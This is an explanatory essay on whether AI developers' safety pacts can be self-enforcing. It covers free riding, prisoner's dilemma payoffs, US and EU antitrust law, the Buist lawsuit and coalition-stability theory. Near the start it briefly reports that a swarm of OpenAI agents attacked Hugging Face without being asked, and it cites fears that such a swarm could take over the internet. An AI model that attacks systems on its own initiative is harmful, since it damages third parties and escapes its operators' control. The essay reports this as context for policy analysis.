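# Self-enforcing coalitions and safety pacts among AI developers

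## AI developers, safety pacts and the free-rider problem

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability of the time. A safety pact is an agreement among such companies to do more for safety than each would do alone. No law requires them to sign one, and they compete for customers, staff and investors, so a pact is likely to last only while each member prefers staying to leaving. Economists have studied the same problem in environmental treaties. A country that cuts its emissions bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with every other country, and in their models, coalitions that last without an outside enforcer tend to be small. It is unclear whether AI developers face the same limit.

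### Who would sign, and what they would promise

The list of frontier developers in late 2026 is short, and people disagree about which companies belong on it. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) lists four leading labs: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Google DeepMind; and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, formerly xAI. A month later, *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) added Meta. The commentator Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks only OpenAI and Anthropic really count and doubts that the others will catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs trail by six or seven months, and would trail by 13 or 14 if they could not follow the American labs so closely. A pact could therefore have two parties, five or more,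 and the calculations below are sensitive to that number.

A pact could take either of two forms. In a research pact, developers do safety research jointly or share their findings. The research covers how to train a model to do what its makers intend (alignment), how to examine the internal process by which it reaches its answers (interpretability), and how to test it before release. Members commit researchers' time and computing power, and they may give a rival something useful.

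In a pacing agreement, developers slow or delay the development or release of more capable models. They could limit development inputs and methods, such as computing power and the use of AI to automate AI research, or hold finished models back for longer testing. ChinaTalk would use "pacing" only for limits on inputs and methods, since delaying a release does not slow the growth of capability inside the lab. Either way, members give up sales for a time and may lose their competitive position.

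### The proposals of 2026

The July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* was signed by 1,171 employees of frontier companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories warned that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They wrote that industry and governments might need to gain time, but that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

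The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing frontier AI development as a whole, but did not ask for the slowdown itself. Some went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that going slower would help a great deal and that no actor is willing to stop alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

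Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and another of the signatories, made a fuller proposal on 12 September in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for urgency. AI systems were doing a growing part of the work of building their successors, a process that researchers call recursive self-improvement. And in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which nobody had asked them to do. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet. His plan has three steps:

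1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that somebody independent can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this at once, on its own.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei conceded that some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
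3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible.

The agreement among companies in democratic countries is a safety pact in the strict sense, and it would depend on the evaluators' checks. Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, but he did not propose a halt. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

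Berkowitz reported that Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all came out in favour within nine hours. Altman promised to admit evaluators too, and according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) he saw no need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before starting work. Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed independent auditors, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* These endorsements were easy to make. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they did not, the essay was a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that an industry's incumbents shape to suit themselves. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* made the same charge.

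The refusal that matters most for a pact among developers came from Meta chief Mark Zuckerberg. In *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, Mathur (2026) reports his argument that each lab already has enough reason to be careful, because users do not want agents that ignore their instructions and companies are liable for the harm their systems cause. Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months on safety and security grounds without asking anyone else to wait. Governments were not receptive either. President Trump rejected the slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* calling the essay an attempt to curb China's AI development.

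### Players, payoffs and free riding

Economists describe situations like this as games, in which each player's result depends on the other players' choices as well as its own. Here the players are the developers. A payoff is a number that measures how well a player does overall in a given outcome. A developer's payoff is its profit plus the value it places on avoiding a disaster.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing its own choice alone. The outcome need not be good for any player.

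A public good benefits people whether or not they paid for it, and does not run out as more people use it. Clean air is the usual example. Much safety work is also a public good. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei described how other companies could adopt a technical safety innovation once its inventors had published it. Restraint is partly a public good too. If one developer holds back a dangerous model for three months, everyone who would have been exposed to it, including rivals, gets three months to prepare.

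Free riding means benefiting from others' effort without contributing to it. Even a developer that sincerely wants the world to have more safety research may be better off leaving most of it to others.

### A benchmark model

A small model makes the problem exact. Take *n* identical developers. Each chooses an amount of safety effort, *q*, and *Q* is the sum of everyone's effort. Each developer gains *b* for every unit of total effort, whoever made it, and pays *c·q²/2* for its own:

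payoff = *b·Q* − *c·q²/2*

Effort can stand for safety research or months of restraint. Because the cost term is squared, doubling the effort quadruples the cost. That seems about right for restraint, since a developer may lose few customers in the first month of delay but many in the sixth.

A developer acting alone adds effort until the benefit to itself of one more unit, *b*, equals the extra cost, *c·q*, so it stops at *q = b/c*. This level is the same whatever other developers do. If all *n* developers acted as one, they would count the benefit of each unit to all of them, *n·b*, and would raise *q* to *n·b/c*.

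This example has two developers, with *b* and *c* set to 1. (Other values only rescale the payoffs, which are in units of *b²/c*.) Without a pact, each makes an effort of 1, the total is 2, and each gets 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Under a pact, each makes an effort of 2, the total is 4, and each gets 4 − 2 = 2. If one signs the pact but secretly makes an effort of only 1, the total is 3. The defector then gets 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, and the developer that complies gets 3 − 2 = 1.

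| Payoffs (A, B) | B complies (effort 2) | B defects (effort 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A complies (effort 2) | 2, 2 | 1, 2.5 |
| A defects (effort 1) | 2.5, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 |

A does better by defecting whether B complies (2.5 against 2) or defects (1.5 against 1), and the same is true for B. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, although both would prefer mutual compliance. This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which two suspects each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, but would both get lighter sentences if they both kept silent.

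Effort in the equilibrium is 1, well above zero, which accounts for part of Zuckerberg's case. A developer acting alone does some safety work for its own reasons, and Meta's delay of Muse is consistent with that. But it stops at 1, whereas the two developers acting together would go to 2. To show that a pact would add nothing, Zuckerberg would have to make the much stronger claim that customers and courts reward a developer for the whole benefit of its caution, including the part that goes to rivals and the public.

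In November, Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before it puts a new frontier model to work on improving the next one. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, as Parekh (2026) pointed out in *AI*, a newsletter post. The gap is in the expected direction. In the benchmark, joint effort is *n* times solo effort, so a legal wait four to six times as long as the voluntary one would fit four to six developers. That match is weak evidence, since Anthropic may just have wanted to start small.

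Other evidence fits a prisoner's dilemma less well. A contributor to the law and security site Lawfare quotes a market-leading company as expecting to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Under the payoffs above, this is not credible, because a developer whose rival complies gets more by defecting. But those payoffs could be wrong. If racing ahead alone is frightening or risky enough to be worth only 1.8 to the defector instead of 2.5, mutual compliance is also an equilibrium, and each developer's remaining worry is that it will be the only one to slow down. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* summarises a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The preprint's two-player race includes a case of exactly this kind, called "Trust", and another, called "Preemption", in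 which both sides race. Which case describes the developers is an empirical question, and public pledges are weak evidence on it.

### How many will join?

With three or more developers, some can sign a pact while others stay out. The signatories form a coalition and make the effort that is best for them jointly, while each outsider does what is best for itself. In the benchmark, three developers without a pact get 2.5 each. If two of them form a coalition and each makes an effort of 2, total effort is 5, and each member gets 5 − 2 = 3. Both members are better off than without a pact, even though the third developer does no more than before. The claim in Fortune's summary of Forlini's article on Meta, that coordinated efforts are doomed if one party does not comply, is therefore too strong in the benchmark.

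The outsider, however, gets 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. In a pact of all three, each would make an effort of 3 and also get 4.5, so the outsider gains nothing by signing. The payoffs total 7.5 with no pact, 10.5 with the coalition of two and 13.5 with all three, so the coalition of two achieves half of the gain from full cooperation.

The central question about safety pacts is how many developers will join if they are free to stay out, and what share of the possible gain they will achieve.

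The benchmark is a simplification, and several of its premises look doubtful for AI. Each needs testing separately, because they do not all push the answer the same way:

- Developers are identical. In fact some lead and some trail, and a leader has more to lose from a slowdown than a laggard does.
- Nobody loses when a rival pulls ahead. Amodei plainly does not believe this about China. He wrote that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party will overtake them.
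- Developers choose once. Real ones meet again with every new model, and can answer a breach.
- No money changes hands, and no other benefit or penalty depends on membership.
- Members can see who is complying, so that a coalition's promises mean something. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that the labs have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they have intellectual property to protect.
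- No authority compels anyone. Amodei would like to change that, since regulation would also bind companies that will not cooperate voluntarily, but passing laws takes time. In the meantime, he argued in a passage that The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes, the companies should work together on standards of their own. Eleven weeks after his first essay, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), there were still no new laws.

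## What makes an agreement self-enforcing, and why a developers' pact has to be one

An agreement is self-enforcing if, even with no court or other authority to punish a breach, each party expects to do at least as well by keeping it as by breaking it, at every point where it could break it. Keeping the agreement is then a Nash equilibrium. A pact between the benchmark's two developers is not self-enforcing, because a developer whose rival complies gets 2 by complying and 2.5 by defecting.

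An agreement is binding if a court will enforce it. Suppose the two developers sign a contract, and a court makes whoever breaks it compensate the other. If B defects while A complies, A's payoff falls from 2 to 1, so B owes A 1. That payment brings A back to 2 and leaves B with 1.5. If both defect, the debts cancel and each gets 1.5. Each developer gets 2 by complying and 1.5 by defecting, whatever the other does, so neither has to trust its rival.

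No one enforces a merely voluntary agreement, and the parties may or may not keep it. Altman's promise to admit outside evaluators is voluntary. Whether it is also self-enforcing depends on what OpenAI would gain by breaking it. Regulation binds companies whether or not they agreed to it.

### Treaties and contracts

Treaties between states are the standard case of agreements that have to enforce themselves. Treaties are binding under international law, but no authority stands above the signatories. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction, and it has no police. States can often leave a treaty, too. In 2011, Canada announced its withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases. Its emissions were far above its target, and it paid no penalty. Economists who model environmental treaties therefore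 assume that a state joins and stays only if it gains by doing so.

Companies, by contrast, routinely sign joint ventures and patent licences with rivals that courts will enforce, and on the face of it they could do the same for safety. An enforceable contract would hold members to their promises, but it would not settle whether anyone joins. In the benchmark with three developers, a contract could hold two members to an effort of 2 each, but the third would still gain nothing by signing, and no court could make it sign.

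So even with perfect contracts, a pact would have one of a treaty's two weaknesses, and antitrust law probably gives pacing agreements the other as well.

### Why a slowdown is legally risky

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US antitrust law of 1890, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. The law firm Holland & Knight explains that the Supreme Court reads this as a ban on unreasonable restraints only, and that judges decide what is unreasonable in two ways. They condemn some agreements outright ("per se"), such as price fixing or an agreement between competitors purely to restrict output, without examining the effect on the market. Where a restraint is part of a legitimate collaboration, they use the "rule of reason" and weigh its benefits for competition against its harms.

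A promise to train less capable models, or to release them later, looks a lot like a promise to restrict output. If a court saw it that way and found no wider collaboration behind it, Holland & Knight doubts that the court would uphold the promise on any safety grounds.

The rule of reason might not protect the pact either, because courts applying it count only benefits to competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. It argued that price competition would lead to unsafe structures, but the Supreme Court rejected that defence. One of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the decision arguably stops courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. Developers could answer that a model which attacks other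 companies' servers is a worse product, so longer testing improves quality. That argument seems stronger for a common testing standard than for a cap on computing power.

Courts generally refuse to enforce illegal contracts, so a developer that slowed down in reliance on an unlawful pact could not recover its losses from a rival that raced ahead. Customers could also sue the members for three times their own losses. In the two-developer benchmark, the pact raises each member's payoff by 0.5, from 1.5 to 2. If each developer expected that antitrust claims would cost it more than 0.5, neither would sign, even if they trusted each other completely.

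### Joint research is safer

Research pacts have much stronger legal protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress passed in 1984 and widened in 1993, requires courts to judge qualifying research ventures by the rule of reason. If the members notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), successful plaintiffs can generally recover only their actual losses rather than triple that amount.

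Holland & Knight calls this protection partial. With some exceptions, the Act's definition of a joint venture excludes agreements that restrict what members sell or what other research they do. The definition would probably cover a joint interpretability laboratory but not a promise to postpone the next training run.

Sharing warnings also carries little antitrust risk. In a 2014 policy statement, the Justice Department and the FTC told companies that exchanging technical information about cyber threats, such as threat signatures and defensive measures, was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement did not cover prices, output or strategic plans. Lawyers writing on the legal publishing site Mondaq argue that AI developers could share model vulnerabilities, misuse and incident reports in a similar way. They see more risk in discussions of capabilities, training investment and release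 dates.

Companies unsure about a plan can use the Justice Department's business-review procedure to ask whether the department intends to challenge it. The FTC's advisory opinions serve a similar purpose. The answers cover only the agencies' own enforcement, so private plaintiffs and states can still sue, though a court may find the agencies' guidance persuasive, according to Mondaq.

The wording of a pact therefore matters. Holland & Knight contrasts an agreement to slow capability development collectively with one to invest jointly in safety research while each developer sets its own timetable. Harder cases, such as capability checkpoints, fall between the two. Developers might agree that a model able to exploit software vulnerabilities on its own at a certain success rate must pass specified alignment tests before they develop it further. This is a safety standard, but it also delays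 the product.

### Does a pact need a waiver?

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government for help with this problem. He said officials need not take part in the labs' discussions, but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). But in October, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown.

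Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could work together on safety without a waiver, Business Today reported. But Altman also welcomed federal safety requirements, in a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The Business Today article also mentions talks about an industry standards body. OpenAI and Anthropic may disagree less than it seems, because a standards body and joint testing probably need no waiver, whereas limits on the pace of development probably do.

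Antitrust officials, past and present, were mostly sceptical, but for different reasons. Mondaq collects their remarks:

- FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson suspects the companies of protecting themselves from newcomers: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging."
- Lina Khan, his predecessor, argued that existing law already deals with dangerous and defective products, and makes no exception for AI.
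- Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said that legitimate collaboration on safety is already legal, so it needs no exemption. He also said that companies can make safe products without coordinating.
- Stanley Woodward, the associate attorney general in charge of the division, thought that the existing framework could accommodate safety cooperation, and offered a meeting to any frontier lab with a concern.

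Kanter is probably right about research pacts. But his claim that companies need not coordinate overlooks the free-rider problem, as Zuckerberg's does.

Ferguson's suspicion is harder to answer, since a cartel that wanted to relax competition could sign the same document as a group that feared a disaster. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes further and calls the companies' request for an exemption a ruse.

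Most of the Chamber of Commerce's experts also opposed an exemption, but many would welcome guidance or quick business-review letters. One expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller likewise thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests.

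The cybersecurity precedent gives Amodei some support, though. A year after the agencies' 2014 statement, Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which included an antitrust exemption for sharing cyber-threat information. The agencies' reassurance was apparently not enough, even for cooperation they regarded as harmless.

### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, before the agencies had decided what to do, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in violation of section 1 of the Sherman Act. They want triple damages and an injunction (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

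The plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' endorsements as acceptance, and say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They argue, in a passage quoted by CBS News, that competitors are not allowed to "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", but they do not allege that the safety fears are fake. Their argument rests on much the same principle as the engineers' case.

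Stan reports that they also present Amodei's waiver request as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's decision not to wait as proof of intent. If courts accept this reasoning, developers will have a reason not to discuss their legal doubts in public, which is a pity, since public discussion is one way to tell a safety pact from a cartel.

The injunction would bar joint limits on the pace of development, on computing and training capacity, and on release dates, but would leave each company free to take its own safety measures, according to Arab48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026). Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs also do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation.

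The weak point of the case is probably the agreement itself. Musk and Altman endorsed an essay, but the endorsements set no speed limit, date or cap on computing power. Lehane confirmed that three of the companies had been working together for several weeks, but joint work on safety is not necessarily an agreement to slow down.

The court has so far dealt with procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In November the judge refused to separate SpaceXAI from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

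### Bills, guidance and European law

Congress came closer to enacting an antitrust exemption than the public debate suggests. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill earlier that year. On 18 September, the plaintiffs in *Buist* pointed out that Congress had not enacted one.

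Anthropic has since shown lawmakers a draft bill of its own. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would require testing and independent evaluation, and would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model. The department could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. This power is for emergencies and would not set the pace of development. In early November the bill was still a private draft and one of several competing proposals, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Neither account mentions an antitrust exemption.

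The Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance on AI safety in September, and the Chamber's experts were still asking for guidance in mid-November. Woodward's openness may not last, since Trump nominated Adam Candeub in July to lead the Antitrust Division (Legal 500, *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update*, 2026).

An American antitrust waiver would not apply in Europe, where the same companies sell their models. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, lists limits on "technical development" as an example, and makes such agreements void. An agreement can be exempt if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. Joint research could plausibly meet these conditions, but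 a slowdown would have more trouble showing that it promotes progress.

The European Commission has punished agreements on technical development before. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. A safety pact would be easier to justify, since the carmakers had held back a technology that reduces harm.

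### What contracts and statutes could bind

The table gives a rough judgement for each part of a pact under the law as it stood in November 2026.

| Part of a safety pact | Could a contract bind it? | Could a statute bind it? |
|---|---|---|
| Money, staff and computing power for joint research | Yes | Yes, but probably unnecessary |
| Quality of the research | Only in part | Only in part |
| Warnings about vulnerabilities and incidents | Yes, if limited to technical matters | Yes |
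| Access for outside evaluators | Yes, with the evaluator | Yes |
| Common tests before release | Uncertain | Yes |
| Limits on pace, computing power or release dates | Probably not without an exemption | Yes |
| Joining the pact | No | Yes, by imposing the same duties on everyone |

Even a lawful research contract can be hard to enforce fully. A court can check whether a developer supplied the promised computing power, but it would struggle to tell whether the developer sent its best researchers or withheld its most useful findings.

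Evaluator access is easier to secure because each developer can contract with an evaluator without reaching an agreement with its rivals. But unless the contract gives rivals rights, the developer and the evaluator can change or end it without the rivals' consent.

A waiver that covered only conversations would not be enough to make limits on pace enforceable. Developers could discuss a limit without fear of the agencies, but a court would enforce it only if they had a lawful contract. Congress could permit such contracts or impose the limits itself, but its power would not extend to Chinese labs, so an agreement that included them would have to be self-enforcing, like a treaty.

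Until then, pacing has to rest on incentives. Each developer may lawfully decide by itself to slow down, and US courts do not treat similar behaviour alone as proof that competitors have made an agreement. A developer may even slow down because it expects its rivals to do the same, and speed up again if they do not, but it cannot safely get their promise first.

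## Coalitions whose value depends on what outsiders do

A developer deciding whether to leave a pact has to consider how the other members would respond. If they kept restraining themselves, it could free ride on their effort, but if they gave up too, everyone would return to the situation before the pact. The standard tools of game theory could not represent this difference until the 1960s.

### One number for each coalition

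Cooperative game theory studies what groups of players can achieve when they can make binding agreements. It usually starts with the characteristic function, which assigns each coalition *S* a single number, *v(S)*, called its worth. This is the total payoff that the coalition's members can secure without anyone else's help and divide among themselves as they like.

A single number can describe a coalition's value if coalitions do not affect one another. Suppose several developers share the cost of a laboratory that tests only their own models, and their rivals neither gain nor lose by it. The saving then depends only on who shares the laboratory.

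A safety pact is different, because everyone benefits from everyone's effort, and developers make more effort together than apart. The traditional way to give a coalition a single value anyway was to use what it could get if everyone else did it as much damage as possible. In the benchmark (with *b* and *c* set to 1), the others do the most damage to a lone developer by making no effort. The developer would then make an effort of 1 and get 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. But the others would also hurt themselves, since each gains by making some effort whatever the rest do.

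The economist Debraj Ray's *Lecture Notes on Binding Agreements* illustrates how badly the worst-case rule can go wrong with three firms that form a cartel to restrict output. Under the rule, a firm should expect to earn nothing if it leaves, because the other two could flood the market, so it should accept any share of the cartel's profit, however small. Ray calls this absurd. The punishment is even stranger in the pollution example in Chander's *The γ-Core and Coalition Formation* (2003), because a country would have to pollute without limit.

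### The partition function

Thrall and Lucas (1963), in *N‐person games in partition function form*, replaced the single number for each coalition with a list of numbers, one for each way the outsiders can be grouped. A partition sorts all the players into groups, with each player in exactly one group, and a group can have just one player. The partition function gives a worth, *v(S; P)*, to each coalition *S* in each partition *P* that contains it. The characteristic function is the special case in which *v(S; P)* is the same for every *P* that contains *S*.

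There are 15 ways to sort four developers into groups. Since the benchmark's developers are identical, only the sizes of the groups matter, which leaves five cases. In a coalition of *s* developers, each unit of effort benefits *s* members, so each member makes an effort of *s*. The coalition's total effort is then *s²*. Adding up over all coalitions gives *Q*, and each member gets

payoff = *Q* − *s²/2*

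With a pact of three and one outsider, for example, *Q* is 9 + 1 = 10. Each member gets 10 − 4.5 = 5.5, and the outsider gets 10 − 0.5 = 9.5.

| Grouping | Total effort | Payoff per developer | Sum of payoffs | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pact of four | 16 | 8 | 32 | 100% |
| A pact of three, one outsider | 10 | 5.5 for members, 9.5 for the outsider | 26 | 67% |
| Two pacts of two | 8 | 6 | 24 | 56% |
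| A pact of two, two outsiders | 6 | 4 for members, 5.5 for outsiders | 19 | 28% |
| No pact | 4 | 3.5 | 14 | 0% |

A coalition's worth is the sum of its members' payoffs. A pair is worth 12 if the other two developers also form a pair, but 8 if they act separately. A lone developer is worth 3.5 when the other three act separately, 5.5 when two of them form a pair, and 9.5 when all three form a coalition.

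These differences are called spillovers. Suppose two coalitions in a partition *P* merge, giving a new partition *P′*. Spillovers are positive if every coalition *S* outside the merger gains from it, so that *v(S; P′)* is greater than *v(S; P)*, and negative if every such coalition loses. All the benchmark's spillovers are positive, though a real pact could harm outsiders, for instance by giving its members a commercial advantage.

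### Two pacts at once

With four developers, an outsider can find a partner. If three have signed a pact, each member gets 5.5, but a member that left to pair up with the outsider would get 6.

The outsider would refuse at first, because it already gets 9.5. But a member that leaves alone loses nothing, since it still gets 5.5 after the pact shrinks to two. Its departure also cuts the first outsider's payoff from 9.5 to 5.5, which gives the two outsiders a reason to sign their own pact and get 6 each. This second pact also raises the payoff of each remaining member of the first from 4 to 6.

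Neither of these rival pacts is easy to break. A developer that left its partner would get 5.5, whether it acted alone or joined the other pact to form a trio. The pacts are rivals only in that they compete for members, since each pair does better because the other exists. If Amodei's plan led American developers to sign one agreement and Chinese developers another, the result might look a little like this, but the benchmark leaves out any race between the two groups, which is a major limitation of the comparison.

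All four developers would still prefer a single pact, which would give each of them 8. Chander and Tulkens (2006), in *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements*, ask why coalitions that cooperate so well internally would not merge. The only good answer they find is that the merged coalition would not last. The benchmark has this problem, because any member of the pact of four could leave and get 9.5 if the other three carried on.

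When Chander and Tulkens wrote, there were few general results about rival coalitions, and much of the work was numerical. They describe a study in which Johan Eyckmans and Michael Finus split the world into six regions and checked, for each of the 203 possible groupings, whether any region would gain by leaving or joining a coalition. Chander and Tulkens knew of no proof that the standard model of environmental treaties always has a grouping in which no one would gain from such a move.

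### The core and what a leaver expects

The core is the set of ways to divide the proceeds of full cooperation so that no coalition could do better by leaving. With a characteristic function, a division is in the core if the members' shares in every coalition *S* add up to at least *v(S)*. If no division meets this condition, the core is empty, and some group always has a reason to leave a pact that includes everyone.

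With a partition function, the test needs one more ingredient, a belief about how the remaining players will regroup. Researchers trace the two best-known beliefs to Hart and Kurz (1983), in *Endogenous Formation of Coalitions*:

- Under the gamma assumption, the remaining players dissolve their coalition and each acts alone. Chander and Tulkens brought this assumption into the study of environmental treaties in the 1990s.
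- Under the delta assumption, the remaining players stay together, or come together, as one coalition.

In the benchmark, each developer gets 8 in the pact of four. Under gamma, a developer that left alone would get 3.5, two that left together would get 4 each, and three would get 5.5 each. No group would gain by leaving, so an equal division is in the core. Some very unequal divisions are also in the core. The pact could give one developer 15.5 and the other three 5.5 each, and still no group would do better by leaving.

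Under delta, a lone leaver gets 9.5. To keep everyone in, the pact would have to give each of the four developers at least 9.5, or 38 in total, but it has only 32 to divide, so the core is empty. The two calculations differ only in the belief about what the others will do.

*The Projective Core of Symmetric Games with Externalities* (Abe and Funaki, 2018) compares five beliefs that a leaver may hold about how the others will react: the worst reaction for the leaver, the best reaction for it, a general break-up, a merger of everyone else, or no reaction. For one developer leaving the benchmark's pact of four, these five beliefs give only two values. The worst reaction is the break-up, which gives the leaver 3.5. Under the other three beliefs, the remaining developers stay together, which gives it 9.5. If spillovers were negative, the break-up would be the best case and the merger the worst,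 because a leaver would then prefer its rivals divided.

The size of the spillover matters as well as its sign. When a benchmark pact of two takes in a third developer, the original members gain 1.5 each and the remaining outsider gains 4. Abe and Funaki's model of public goods assumes instead that a coalition's growth benefits its members more than it benefits outsiders. If the benefit to members also rises at an increasing rate as the coalition grows, they find that a coalition of everyone is stable even if a member who leaves expects no reaction from the others, and that no other grouping is stable.

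Their assumption makes a great difference in the benchmark. A pact of three gives each member 9 − 4.5 = 4.5 from its joint effort, after costs. Suppose an outsider received only half of that, perhaps because members kept some findings to themselves. A developer that left the pact of four would then get 2.25 from the others' work and 0.5 from its own, for a total of 2.75. This is far below the 8 it would get by staying, so it would stay even if it were certain the other three would carry on.

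### Two schools of thought

Economists using much the same model of pollution reached opposite conclusions about how many countries a treaty could include. Tulkens (1997), in *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, named the two camps. The "small stable coalitions" school, which included Scott Barrett, Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco, held that only small groups of countries would ever sign a treaty together. The "grand stable coalition" school, mainly Chander and Tulkens himself, held that a treaty of all countries could last. Chander and Tulkens also published a formula for sharing the costs of such a treaty, under which no country or group of countries would do better with a smaller treaty of its own.

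Tulkens attributed the disagreement to two notions of stability. The small-coalition school considers one country leaving while the rest keep cooperating. The grand-coalition school also considers groups leaving, which makes its test stricter, but it assumes that everyone left behind then stops cooperating. In the benchmark, that assumption makes the test easier to pass overall.

Barrett objected that the remaining countries could not credibly threaten to stop cooperating if one left. Chander and Tulkens replied that the threat would be rational. They argued that tolerating a defector makes sense only if it is unimportant. If it is a large polluter, or was due to pay much of the cost, the treaty loses so much when it leaves that the others do better by threatening to dissolve the coalition. If a country believes that threat, it will not leave. Chander and Tulkens also accused the rival approach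 of giving free riding a kind of legitimacy.

The benchmark's numbers support Barrett. Once a developer has left the pact of four, the other three get 5.5 each if they stay together and 3.5 each if they break up, so each would lose 2 by carrying out the threat to break up. The leaver's importance explains why they would want to make that threat, but does not reduce the loss from carrying it out.

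Chander answers that the break-up would be temporary. In his example with three countries, each gets 1/3 under a full treaty and nothing without one. If one stays out while the other two cooperate, the outsider gets 3/8 and the pair get 1/8 each. The pair could accept that, or they could dissolve their coalition, which would leave all three with nothing and wanting to negotiate again. If everyone expects that only a treaty of all three will ever take effect, dissolving means each of the pair gives up 1/8 now for 1/3 a little later. By the same reasoning, three benchmark developers would give up 5.5 now for 8 later, which is worthwhile as long as the delay reduces the value of the later payoff by less than about 31%.

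The argument is ingenious, but it works only if the players share that expectation, and Chander concedes that his repeated game has other equilibria. He thinks players would settle on the full treaty because each can work out that it is best for all of them, but an outsider that doubts the others' resolve may still prefer to wait. *A Farsighted Stable Set for Partition Function Games* (Chander, 2015) later extended his defence of full cooperation to a broader class of games in which players look many moves ahead.

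### What a departing developer should expect

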